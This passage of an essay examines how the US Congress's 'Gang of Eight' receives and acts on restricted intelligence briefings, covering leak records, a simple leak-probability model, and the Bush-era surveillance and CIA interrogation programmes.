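Leaders who dislike what they hear can tell the President so. Defenders of restricted briefings emphasize this, and Hoekstra was the bluntest of them. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, in 2009. He said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. Erwin, who repeats the story, does not name the policy, so it is hard to judge how much Hoekstra achieved. Hoekstra was a Republican, like Bush, and had chaired the House committee for part of Bush's time in office. Bush might have been less receptive to a ranking member from the opposing party.

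Some evidence suggests that an opponent can succeed too. In 2004 *Time* reported that Nancy Pelosi, then House minority leader and so one of the eight, "came unglued" when she learned of a CIA plan to influence the coming election in Iraq. She had strong words by telephone with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, according to Rediff (2004), an Indian news site that summarised the story. Rice's spokesman would not say whether a presidential finding existed, but said the administration had decided not to help individual candidates covertly. A senior official hinted to *Time* that the White House had scaled back its plans under pressure from Congress, according to a passage quoted in Emptywheel's *Fred Hiatt Loves Torture* (2010). The sources were anonymous, and the pressure may have come from several people. Still, this example is more specific than Hoekstra's, and the spokesman's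 statement is consistent with it.

An objection works by making an administration worry about the consequences. If the operation goes wrong, the President can no longer say that congressional leaders supported it. Those leaders may also be able to make trouble for the administration in the meantime, most obviously through funding.

### Withholding money

The CIA can start a covert action without congressional approval of the particular operation by drawing on its Reserve for Contingencies, which Congress funds in advance for unexpected needs. By law, the CIA's director must first notify both intelligence committees and both appropriations committees of the plan to spend from the reserve. The law ties this notice to the covert action reporting rules, so it can presumably be restricted to the eight as well.

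The CIA generally has to ask Congress to replenish the reserve each year. If the leaders agree that an operation should stop, they can press the intelligence committees to refuse. Once Congress has denied money for an activity, the law bars an intelligence agency from spending any of its available funds on it.

But the leaders would first have to tell the committees about the operation, as Erwin points out, or else ask members to cut a budget without knowing why. A budget cut might not affect an operation that is cheap or ends before the next budget. Refusing to refill the reserve might also hurt other operations that the same leaders support. Withholding money is therefore most useful against a long and expensive programme, such as arming a foreign force for several years, and of little use against a single act of sabotage.

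### Making the secret public

The Senate has a formal procedure for publishing classified information over the President's objection. Any member of its intelligence committee may request a vote on disclosure, and the committee must meet within five days. If it votes to publish something the executive branch wants kept secret, it must notify and consult the majority and minority leaders before it tells the President. According to Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law, the Senate added the consultation requirement in 2004, presumably so that the leaders could try to settle the matter first.

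The committee may publish after five days unless the President objects personally and in writing. To object, the President must give reasons and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The two party leaders together, or a majority of the committee, may then refer the question to the full Senate. Senators debate it in closed session, then vote in open session without revealing the information at issue. They can approve publication, reject it or send the final decision back to the committee.

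This procedure is meant for information the committee already has, so it is not much help to someone who has heard a secret in a restricted briefing. The committee has up to fifteen voting members, and the majority party has a one-vote edge. The Senate's majority and minority leaders belong to the committee but cannot vote. A vice chair who wanted publication would need at least one vote from the majority party, and would have to persuade colleagues who did not know the secret.

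A more drastic option is to disclose the information in a congressional proceeding. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress may not be questioned "in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber, which protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the papers into its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and an aide who helped him, but did not cover the arrangements to have a private publisher print the papers.

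A leader could therefore describe a covert action in a speech on the House or Senate floor without facing prosecution for the speech. A call to a reporter would not have the same protection, and the chamber could discipline the member in either case. The speech would also make the operation public and end any chance of quiet negotiation. Giving the speech makes sense only if the leader is sure that the operation is seriously wrong, and it is hard to be that sure after an oral briefing with no papers and no lawyer.

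### No veto, and no body of eight

None of these powers lets the leaders, individually or together, veto an operation before it begins. Under Howard Baker's provision in the 1980 law, the full committees have no veto either.

The eight also have less power than a committee of the same size would. The law names them as people who may receive a notice, but gives them no chair, vote or staff of their own. The legal right to demand documents about a covert action belongs to the two intelligence committees. The power to issue subpoenas belongs to the Senate committee, whose chair or vice chair may sign one that the committee has authorised. If the eight disagree, they have no way to reach a collective decision, and a President can listen only to the leaders who approve.

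### What a leader can judge without experts

An experienced politician can judge without expert help whether an operation would disgrace the country if it became public, whether an ally would forgive it, and whether the aim is worth the lives at risk. Pelosi, for example, did not need a lawyer or an engineer to object to interfering in an election. This kind of judgment was much of what the 1980 sponsors wanted from the eight.

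Legal and technical questions are harder. Harman had been in the Gang of Eight since 2003, but it was only in January 2006, after Bush had publicly disclosed the programme, that she told him in a letter that she had "reviewed the law" and "now" believed the limited briefings were illegal. She could have read the statute at any time, but a committee lawyer who knew about the programme might have noticed at the start that it collected intelligence and so did not fit the exception for covert action.

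Findings about AI would often raise technical questions. Suppose officials tell a leader that a new model can disable equipment at a power station. How alarming that is depends on whether the testers gave the model inside information about the equipment, how many of its attempts succeeded, whether older models can do the same, and whether the manufacturer has a fix. A specialist would quickly ask about these things, but a leader briefed without one might not know to. Without notes, the leader would also struggle to check the answers against what another official said six months later.

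Supporters of tight limits can fairly reply that every extra person adds some risk, and that aides are harder to hold publicly accountable than elected leaders. But adding one cleared expert for each leader would bring the group to only sixteen. House leaders would have to borrow committee staff, because they could not use ordinary personal-office aides for compartmented material. The administration could let the experts attend without any change in statute.

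## The record on leaks

The main argument for restricted briefings is that eight people are less likely to leak a secret than forty or fifty. A proper test would compare how many secrets reached the press when only the eight were told and when similar secrets went to both full committees. Administrations do not publish the figures this would require, and investigators rarely discover who leaked a secret. The available evidence is less direct: intelligence officials' statements about Congress, a few cases involving members and their staff, the records of leak investigations, and a review of how the Justice Department searched for sources in Congress after several leaks in 2017.

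### What intelligence officials said about Congress

For his 1997 study, Snider interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former members of Congress, their staff, and officials from intelligence agencies and elsewhere in the executive branch. They spoke off the record, and he attributed almost none of their views by name. Agency staff gave Congress "high marks" for protecting intelligence. Beyond "a handful of widely reported and somewhat dated examples", none of them could point to a secret that a member or an aide had compromised. Nobody thought the problem serious enough to justify sending Congress less material, or less sensitive material. They worried more about members lawfully asking agencies to declassify a report, or remove its sources, for use in a political argument.

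This is fairly good evidence in Congress's favour, because intelligence officers have good reason to resent leaks and could complain freely in an anonymous interview. The CIA was also sharing much more with Congress than it once had, giving it 204 classified reports in 1975, not counting its daily bulletin, and about 1,800 in 1979.

The people Snider interviewed could report only the leaks they knew about and could trace to Congress. When a secret appears in a newspaper without a named source, an agency may never learn whether it came from a senator, an aide or one of its own employees. Some interviewees also depended on the committees for their budgets, and Snider had been the Senate committee's general counsel, so a few may have softened their answers. The study did not measure how often secrets leaked or compare briefings for eight people with briefings for a full committee.

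Some of Snider's interviews suggest that Congress's good reputation for keeping secrets partly reflected what agencies chose not to tell it. One CIA analyst had seen a report that a foreign government was trying to develop weapons of mass destruction. The analyst knew that certain members would want to hear about it but expected them to leak it, and "hoped and prayed" to avoid having to decide whether to tell them. An intelligence committee then happened to request a briefing that covered the report. A congressional staffer described the secrecy rules as unenforced, like a speed limit on a freeway where "they aren't writing any tickets."

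Briefing only a few legislators does not always prevent leaks. In 1987 Congress learned that the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union technology for making submarines quieter. CIA analysts later found signs of further violations, but these did not convince the State and Defense departments. The CIA repeatedly briefed a small group of congressmen who wanted sanctions against the company, and the most damaging information appeared in the press. Snider does not say who leaked it, but the congressmen had an obvious motive, which keeping the group small did not remove.

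The Chile disclosures of 1974 are better evidence for keeping the group small. Michael Harrington could leak only what was in the transcript of William Colby's testimony. Colby had kept the coup attempt out of the transcript by telling only Lucien Nedzi about it, and it stayed secret until 1975. But it was also what Congress most needed to know, and Nedzi did not act on it.

### Four cases from Congress

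Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, was vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee in 1985 and 1986. In January 1987, just after the committee voted not to publish its draft report on the Iran-Contra affair, he broke the committee's confidence by letting an NBC reporter read the unclassified draft. He left the committee that month and publicly admitted the leak in July.

In March 1995, Representative Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. The victims were an American innkeeper and a captured guerrilla married to an American lawyer. Torricelli openly acknowledged the disclosure and defended it as a matter of conscience. The House ethics committee took no action against him because it found the House's secrecy oath ambiguous. Torricelli had learned of the connection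 from Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, and not through an official briefing. The CIA later withdrew Nuccio's access to its secrets.

The case against Senator Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, is more serious but unproved. On June 19, 2002, the director of the National Security Agency testified at a closed session of the two intelligence committees' joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks. He described two messages that the agency had intercepted the day before the attacks and translated only afterwards. CNN reported their contents within hours. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that a Fox News correspondent had told the FBI that Shelby, then the Senate committee's vice chairman, had given him the information. Shelby denied leaking anything classified. The Justice Department did not prosecute him and referred the matter to the Senate ethics committee, which closed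 it in 2005 without action.

James Wolfe was the Senate intelligence committee's director of security, in charge of protecting its secrets. In October 2018 he pleaded guilty to one count of lying to FBI agents about his repeated contacts with reporters, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024). Investigators suspected him of passing on sensitive information, but prosecutors never charged him with disclosing any, so his conviction does not establish that he leaked secrets.

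An earlier leak damaged Congress more than any of these. In 1976 someone gave the television reporter Daniel Schorr a draft of the Pike committee's report on the intelligence agencies, and *The Village Voice* printed it before the security review was complete. The House voted to block official publication. Schorr refused to name his source, and a House investigation did not identify the person.

None of these leaks is known to have come from a restricted briefing. Leahy showed a reporter a committee draft, Torricelli got his information from a State Department official, Shelby had attended a hearing of two full committees, and a whole committee produced the Pike report. This is only weak evidence that the eight-leader rule works, because restricted briefings are a small share of everything Congress hears and would account for few of the known leaks even if they were no safer than other briefings.

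Restricting those briefings to the Gang of Eight would not have kept out every suspected leaker. Shelby was a member in 2002, and Leahy had been one until the new Congress began in January 1987. Membership depends on rank, and a party leader or senior committee member may have closer relations with reporters, and more to gain from a story, than a junior member.

Limiting a briefing to congressional leaders did not always keep its subject out of the press. In 2004, *Time* learned of a CIA plan to influence Iraq's election. The plan had angered Nancy Pelosi, but the story might have come from Congress, the administration or both.

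### Leaks from the executive branch

Many more of the known cases involve people who worked for the executive branch. *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media*, by Rottman, Noble and colleagues, lists 65 cases between 1778 and 2019 in which the government formally investigated a leak, prosecuted someone or tried to make a reporter reveal a source. Of the 23 entries dated 2010 or later, Wolfe's is the only one named for a congressional employee. The others include those of Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, and Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, who both copied secret documents in bulk. David Petraeus, also on the list, pleaded guilty in 2015 to mishandling classified information after giving his biographer notebooks that contained it.

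The list understates Congress's share of leaks because it has no entries for Leahy, Torricelli or Shelby, although its compilers meant to include formal investigations by Congress. The executive branch also has far more potential leakers. Several million people hold security clearances, most of them government employees, contractors or members of the armed forces, while Congress has 535 voting members and a much smaller number of cleared staff. A longer list of executive branch cases therefore does not prove that the average official is more likely to leak than the average senator. But keeping a secret from most of Congress does not reduce the number of possible sources in the executive branch, which is the larger group.

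Congress has sometimes looked for a leaker in its own ranks when the source was elsewhere. In 1848 the Senate held the reporter John Nugent for about a month for refusing to say who gave him the treaty ending the war with Mexico. Rottman and colleagues think his source was probably James Buchanan, the Secretary of State. In 1890 a Senate committee spent five months investigating the leak of another treaty and inspected the press gallery for cracks through which reporters might be listening, but it did not find the source.

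Modern investigations seldom reach a conclusion either. Between 2005 and 2009, intelligence agencies reported 183 leaks of classified information to the Justice Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years*. The FBI opened 26 investigations, perhaps some on its own initiative, and identified 14 suspects. When it gave Congress these figures in April 2010, prosecutors had charged none of the 14. The totals do not separate suspects in Congress from those in the executive branch. Because so few leaks are traced to anyone, the identified cases may be a poor guide to where most leaks come from.

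The FBI said that agencies' leak reports usually contained too little information to start an investigation. Most often, the agency had failed to identify everyone with authorised access to the leaked information. This is a practical reason to brief small groups and keep careful records, because investigators can work through a short, complete list of recipients.

The number of leaked stories is also weak evidence about restricted briefings, because it doesn't show how many began with someone in Congress. In July 2017, Republicans on the Senate's homeland security committee published a list of at least 125 news articles to support their claim that "an avalanche" of leaks was harming national security, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *US Senate report on leaks and national security is deeply flawed* (2017). The press-freedom group objected that the senators had named more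 than 100 reporters.

In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen argues that presidents complain about leaks but rarely punish them because leaks are useful to the executive branch. Officials can anonymously test an idea, answer a critic or reassure the public. He calls many of these disclosures "pleaks", something between leaks and deliberate plants, because nobody has fully authorised or forbidden them. By the usual count, the government had prosecuted eleven people for leaks to the media since 1917, eight of them under President Obama. Pozen writes that the executive branch is "where most of the action takes place", but his article is about that branch, so the remark partly reflects his subject and is not a measured comparison with Congress.

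If Pozen is right, presidents object less to disclosure itself than to disclosure they don't control. In that case, legislators do pose a special problem, because a president cannot dismiss them and often cannot predict what they want the public to know. But his argument also makes it harder to assume that secrets are safe in the executive branch until they reach Congress.

Suspected leaks from inside the executive branch continued in 2026. In October the FBI arrested a government contractor for allegedly giving national defence information to someone who repeatedly published classified material online, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). The contractor held a Top Secret clearance and allegedly read intelligence reports he did not need for his job, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's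 *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, the main law they use against leakers.

Senior officials have also been suspected of leaking. Bloomberg's *FBI Probes Former Counterterror Chief Joe Kent in Leak Inquiry* (2026) reported that in March the FBI was investigating Joe Kent, who had just resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center, over alleged disclosures of classified information. The inquiry had begun months before he resigned in protest at the war with Iran, according to the article, which relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

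### The search for sources in Congress

The best account of modern leak investigations involving Congress comes from the Justice Department's inspector general, who reviewed four that the department opened in 2017 after CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published classified information. Prosecutors used subpoenas and court orders to obtain communications records of two Democratic members of Congress and 43 people who were congressional staff when the articles appeared. Of the staff, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 worked for Republicans and two held nonpartisan posts.

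Most of these records showed only who had contacted whom and when. Investigators obtained the contents of only one former aide's messages. The department closed all four investigations without charging anyone with disclosing classified information. Wolfe's prosecution came from a separate investigation that grew out of one of the four.

In two of the four cases, investigators turned to Congress largely because of timing. In the first, about 155 people across both branches had seen or might have seen the secret. The FBI began with executive branch employees, then learned that the department had let at least six members of Congress and 22 staff read some of the material. Hours after they read it, one of the reporters on the story had asked the FBI for comment on related classified information. Suspecting Congress was reasonable, because executive officials had known the secret for much longer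 without it appearing in the press.

The second case shows how misleading such clues can be. A senior committee aide had visited the room where staff could read the classified documents. Phone records showed that the aide was in contact with all three reporters on the story from immediately before the visit until shortly after publication. A colleague had also told the FBI that they suspected the aide of leaking. Investigators obtained warrants for the aide's private accounts, but after an interview in 2020 they concluded that the aide "likely did not leak" the information. Phone records supported the aide's statement that contact with two of the reporters had begun well before the leak, and prosecutors found that the colleague had little basis for the accusations.

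More than 200 people had access to the secret in that second case, and investigators looked beyond Congress. In that case and related ones, they interviewed more than 96 current and former executive branch employees and examined over 75,000 text messages from FBI phones. They could not prove who was responsible, so the lack of charges clears neither Congress nor the executive branch.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no sign that the career prosecutors had acted for political reasons. But its report criticised seizing staff members' records only because they had read a secret shortly before it was published. Such seizures expose staff to investigation for doing their jobs, and could reveal which officials have confided in Congress about wrongdoing. In 2023 the department began requiring prosecutors to get approval from its public corruption specialists and the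 local U.S. attorney before obtaining such records from a phone or internet company. In 2024 it also required them to notify the department's leaders.

Legislators therefore have their own reason to want a short list of recipients. Anyone on the list may become a suspect if the secret leaks, and aides who never see it have less to fear from a leak investigation.

### Cutting Congress off after a leak

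Presidents have twice restricted Congress's access to secrets soon after a leak, without publicly proving that Congress was responsible. The first restriction followed a *Washington Post* report that intelligence officials had told members of Congress in a closed briefing that another terrorist attack was highly likely. On October 5, 2001, President Bush signed a memorandum to the heads of the State, Treasury, Defense and Justice departments, the CIA and the FBI. Only they, or officials they chose, could brief Congress on classified or sensitive law enforcement information, and they could brief only the Gang of Eight.

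The memorandum went much further than the 1980 law, which covers the most sensitive covert actions. Under Bush's order, members of the armed services committees could not have received an ordinary secret briefing on a war the country was about to fight. The eight people who could be briefed were able to keep the information secret, but they could not do the work of the committees that needed it. Legislators from both parties objected, and within days Bush relaxed the order so that other committees could receive briefings again.

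The second cut followed the US bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities on June 21, 2025. Democrats were already complaining that the administration had not briefed some members beforehand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, then used satellite photographs to produce an early assessment of the damage, marked "low confidence". Late on June 23, the administration posted it to CAPNET, a system for sharing classified information with Congress. CNN reported parts of it the next afternoon, and *The New York Times* followed. They reported that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only months, though President Trump had said that they "obliterated" the sites.

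Administration officials blamed Congress for the leak and planned to post less on CAPNET, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "Almost as soon as we put the information on CAPNET, it leaks," one said. The timing gave them grounds for suspicion, but people outside Congress must have had the assessment too, because it existed before it reached CAPNET and was meant to help the administration decide whether to bomb the sites again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that the Pentagon was investigating the leak with the FBI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pete Hegseth announces intelligence leak investigation as Pentagon hit with more controversy*.

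House Speaker Mike Johnson said Democrats had offered the documents "for view", according to Axios' *Leaks are a problem*. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House intelligence committee and a former FBI agent, said officials were often afraid to speak honestly in briefings because they did not trust Congress to keep quiet. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, thought the administration was simply embarrassed by the assessment. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the leak "unacceptable", but said the same of using "unsubstantiated speculation" to justify cutting off Congress.

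Two days later Himes and the committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, wrote jointly to the Attorney General and the FBI director that they were "aware of no evidence suggesting who was the source" (Crawford and Himes, 2025). They asked for an investigation, promised to review their committee's security controls, and said they expected agencies to keep sharing classified reports. The letter is more persuasive than Johnson's accusation because leaders of both parties signed it, including one who had said he was "furious" about the mishandling of secrets. No official appears to have publicly named the source since.

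Withholding information because it might leak can lead to bad decisions. Before the Senate voted on the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence officials told its intelligence committee to expect a war of at least six months with many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of these predictions, and the ground fighting ended within days. A former intelligence official told Snider that the agencies had known how poorly trained the Iraqi troops were, but had perhaps not emphasised this to Congress for fear that a leak would reveal which units were weakest. A former committee staffer thought the agencies hadn't known.

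### How much does a smaller group help?

A simple calculation shows the assumptions behind the argument for small groups. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has the same probability *p* of leaking it, independently of the others. Each person keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* people keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

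Suppose each person briefed has a 0.5% chance of leaking, independently of the others. With eight people, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995^8, or about 4%. With 46 people, it is about 21%. Roughly 46 people would know if the President told both full committees and the four party leaders, since the House committee had 27 members in June 2025 and the Senate committee has up to 15 voting members. Restricting the briefing to eight people seems to cut the risk by four-fifths.

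But that calculation leaves out everyone in the executive branch who already knows. The next table adds them, assuming each person has the same 0.5% chance of leaking.

| Executive officials who know | Chance of a leak if 8 legislators know | Chance of a leak if 46 legislators know |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | 21% |
| 20 | 13% | 28% |
| 200 | 65% | 71% |

If 200 officials know the secret, restricting the briefing to the eight leaders lowers the risk of a leak by only about six percentage points. Briefing 38 more legislators matters only if none of the other 208 people leaks, and at least one probably will. If only 20 officials know, the restriction cuts the risk by more than half. The eight-leader rule therefore gives the most protection to secrets that the executive branch also holds tightly, as the 1991 conferees expected.

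The figure of 200 people with access is plausible for some secrets, since about 155 people in one of the 2017 cases and more than 200 in another had or may have had access. But neither case involved a covert action restricted to the eight, and the most sensitive operations may involve far fewer officials. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because the public record does not contain the figures needed to estimate the real probability for either branch.

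Some people are also probably more likely to leak than others. A legislator who talks to reporters every day may be a greater risk than an engineer who never does. Suppose each legislator has a 2% chance of leaking and each of the 200 officials still has a 0.5% chance. The chance of a leak is then 69% with eight legislators and 86% with 46, so the restriction looks much more worthwhile. If legislators are the more careful group, as Snider's interviewees suggested, the restriction achieves less than the table implies.

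The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to leak, which is doubtful. An operation that looks illegal or foolish gives many people a reason to leak at the same time, while a routine one may give nobody a reason. After the first story appears, others may feel free to confirm it or add details. The people who know a secret also share habits and loyalties, so two members of the same faction may behave alike.

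If the 0.5% applies to each 180-day period instead of to the whole life of the secret, the chance of a leak among eight people rises to about 15% after four periods, or roughly two years. Among 46 people it reaches 60%. A longer delay before telling the committees therefore gives more protection, so an administration has a reason to keep renewing the restriction.

Restricting a secret to a small group may discourage some leaks and encourage others. Someone who knows that only 28 people have the secret may keep quiet because investigators would have few suspects. But a leader who believes an operation is illegal, and who cannot discuss it with a lawyer or a colleague, has fewer legitimate ways to stop it and may be more tempted to call a reporter.

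## Surveillance and interrogation programmes known to a few leaders

Two programmes of the George W. Bush administration show most fully what congressional leaders do with secrets they cannot share. The National Security Agency intercepted communications inside the United States without court orders, and the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and brutally interrogated some of them. Officials told a few leaders early on, but told most committee members only after the press had exposed the programmes in late 2005.

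| | Surveillance | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 4, 2001 | August 2002 (harsh techniques) |
| First briefings for committee leaders | October 25, 2001 | September 4 and 27, 2002 |
| Main press disclosure | December 15, 2005 | November 2, 2005 (secret prisons) |
| All Senate committee members informed | May 2006 | September 6, 2006 |

### Surveillance without court orders

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet asked Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency, whether the agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority, and listed what it could do with more authority. President Bush signed an order based on that list and renewed it about every 45 days, according to the Intelligence Community Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The order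 let the agency intercept calls and emails entering or leaving the United States if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The agency also collected phone and email metadata (records of who had contacted whom and when) in bulk. It did both without orders from the court that Congress had set up in 1978 to supervise such surveillance.

On October 25, Hayden and White House officials briefed the Gang of Four: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House committee, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate committee. The Senate voted 98 to 1 that day to pass the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's legal surveillance powers. Almost none of the senators who voted can have known that the President had already authorised surveillance outside the law they were amending.

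The Intelligence Community Inspectors General counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between that day and January 17, 2007. Only 17 came before the press disclosure, so officials briefed Congress about seven times as often in the 13 months after it as in the four years before.

Even 17 is more than any one leader heard. Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) lists five briefings he could have attended before the disclosure: two in 2003, one in 2004 and two in 2005. The memorandum draws partly on his and his aides' memories, so it probably shows him in a good light. It dates his first briefing to January 2003, but Talking Points Memo, a news site, reported when he released his letter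 that the first one came in July 2003.

Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney on July 17, 2003, the day of a briefing. He said that because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing had reminded him of a Pentagon data-mining project led by John Poindexter, and he worried about where the administration was heading. He told Cheney that he was keeping a handwritten copy of the letter. Cheney never replied.

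Officials in the executive branch had a similar problem. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the government on what the law permits, but until May 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer there who knew about the programme. Even his superior, Jay Bybee, did not know that Yoo was writing opinions on it. After Yoo left, Patrick Philbin and then Jack Goldsmith gained access and soon found serious flaws in those opinions. Yoo had argued that the 1978 surveillance law did not apply to wartime operations, but he had not mentioned its section allowing 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war. He had also described some of the agency's activities inaccurately. Philbin began raising concerns with the Attorney General in August 2003, weeks after Rockefeller had complained that he could not consult a lawyer.

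In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for a hospitalised Attorney General, refused to certify that the programme was lawful. On March 10 the administration called in all eight leaders, the first time the party leaders had attended a briefing on the programme. Hayden decided the next day to continue without the Justice Department's approval, partly because the members "were supportive of continuing the Program", according to a draft report by the agency's inspector general that Adler and colleagues quote. Edward Snowden had leaked the draft. The government has released no official account of what anyone said at the meeting, so outsiders cannot tell how well the leaders understood the department's objection.

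Several senior officials prepared to resign. On March 19, within months of the lawyers learning about the programme, their objections led Bush to withdraw authority for its bulk collection of internet metadata. In July the surveillance court approved a version under its own supervision.

### How the rest of Congress found out

Meanwhile, the intelligence committees were working on surveillance policy, though most of their members did not know about the programme. In October 2002 Hayden testified in public to the committees' joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks and urged members to ask their constituents where they wanted the line between security and liberty. Thirteen of the Senate committee's fifteen members and eighteen of the House committee's twenty did not know that he had been running the programme for a year. In the spring of 2005, when most members still had not been told,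 the Senate committee held three public hearings on renewing parts of the PATRIOT Act.

Before *The New York Times* published the story in December 2005, Hayden asked Rockefeller to tell the paper's editors that he supported the programme and feared that publication would harm national security. Rockefeller did not. When the administration claimed the full support of Congress after publication, he released his letter, which UPI (2005) described as written proof that he had held serious concerns since 2003.

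A month later, Harman and then the Congressional Research Service questioned whether it was legal to notify only the eight leaders. Cumming (2006), in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, reasoned that if the programme was intelligence collection, as it seemed to be, limiting notice in this way "would appear to be inconsistent with the law".

Cumming also wrote that the administration would probably defend itself by citing custom and the Senate committee's 1980 report, which accepted that agencies might withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a collection programme in extremely rare cases. But he pointed out that the report did not explicitly let agencies hide a programme's existence, and most of the committee had not known that this one existed.

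In March 2006 the administration agreed to brief seven members of the Senate committee, and in May it gave every member some access. It also gave access to three staff members, but not to the Democrats' own counsel. The committee did not see the President's orders and the legal opinions behind them until October 2007, six years after the programme began.

In January 2007 the administration moved the interceptions under the surveillance court. In 2008 Congress gave much of the surveillance a legal basis, instead of ending it, by passing the FISA Amendments Act. The act gave the court a role in reviewing how the government collected foreign intelligence, protected phone and internet companies from lawsuits over their help, and ordered inspectors general to review the surveillance.

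### Detention and interrogation by the CIA

In March 2002 the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, a suspected senior al-Qaeda figure. He was the first of 119 known prisoners in its detention programme, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). On August 1 the Office of Legal Counsel approved harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The CIA called these "enhanced interrogation techniques" and used them first on Abu Zubaydah and eventually on 39 prisoners in all.

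The Senate committee had asked about his interrogation that spring and summer, but nobody told it about the planned methods. The CIA briefed Goss and Pelosi on September 4, and Graham, Shelby and their staff directors on September 27. Both briefings came after the harsh interrogation had begun.

Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, asked several times for more information. CIA officials knew that he would leave the committee in January 2003 and delayed further briefings until he had left, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). In one internal email, CIA staff discussed getting "off the hook on the cheap".

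Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, succeeded Graham, and the CIA briefed him in February 2003. Rockefeller, the new vice chairman, did not attend. In June 2004 the two men received a report by the CIA's inspector general on detention and interrogation, under rules that barred them from sharing it with the rest of the committee. The secret 2002 legal opinion that approved waterboarding was attached. Carl Levin, a Democrat on the committee, had repeatedly asked the administration for that opinion. In July 2005 he was still questioning a nominee about it, unaware that his committee's leaders had received it a year earlier.

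Rockefeller tried to start an investigation. In March 2005 all seven Democrats on the committee asked Roberts for one, and Rockefeller and Harman took the request to Cheney, who opposed it. The committee's Republican majority refused. On November 8 the full Senate rejected Levin's proposal for an independent commission, 55 to 43.

The next day the CIA destroyed its videotapes of the 2002 interrogations. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, CIA lawyers had warned a week earlier that commissions "tend to make very broad document production demands". Rockefeller had asked about videotapes at a briefing in March, but the CIA official briefing him had not told him that they existed.

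*The Washington Post* had revealed the secret prisons on November 2. Around the same time, at the direction of Cheney's office, the CIA briefed several Republican senators outside the intelligence committee to influence negotiations on a bill about the treatment of detainees. They included the leaders of the Appropriations Committee and its defence subcommittee. Most members of the intelligence committee, which was responsible for overseeing the CIA, had still not been briefed on the programme. This makes it hard to believe secrecy was the only reason for keeping the group small.

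In March 2006 Goss, by then the CIA's director, gave the full Senate committee an account that left out the prisons' locations and the list of harsh techniques. The members heard about the techniques on September 6, the day Bush announced the programme to the public. He had just moved the programme's last 14 prisoners to Guantánamo Bay.

Congress passed a bill limiting CIA interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed it in March 2008. President Obama imposed the same limit by executive order in January 2009.

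The committee's own investigation began after *The New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the tapes had been destroyed. Rockefeller sent two aides to read the CIA's internal cables, and they found treatment far harsher than the agency had described. The committee finished the full study in December 2012, drawing on more than six million pages of CIA records, and published a summary two years later.

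Republicans on the committee rejected the study's claim that the CIA had obstructed Congress. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) objected that no witnesses had been interviewed for the study and that it created a "false impression" that the agency was actively misleading policymakers. They also pointed out that Hayden, who took over the CIA in 2006, had briefed every member of both committees. The lack of interviews is a weakness, though a criminal investigation had kept many witnesses away for much of the time. The CIA sent its own long list of objections in June 2013, but its director, John Brennan, wrote in the covering memorandum that the techniques were "not an appropriate method to obtain intelligence" and promised not to revive them.

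Officials never agreed whether the interrogation programme was a covert action. Dennis Blair, nominated as Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that neither it nor the surveillance programme was one, but Hayden said in April 2009 that the interrogation programme "began life as a covert action", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). Even if Hayden was right and the eight-leader rule applied, the CIA's first briefings reached only four of the eight. The administration could perhaps have argued that the techniques were a detail of an operation it had already reported, but Senator Feinstein wrote in her foreword to the study that the covert action authority Bush approved in September 2001 did not contemplate coercive interrogation.

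### The Pelosi dispute and the missing records

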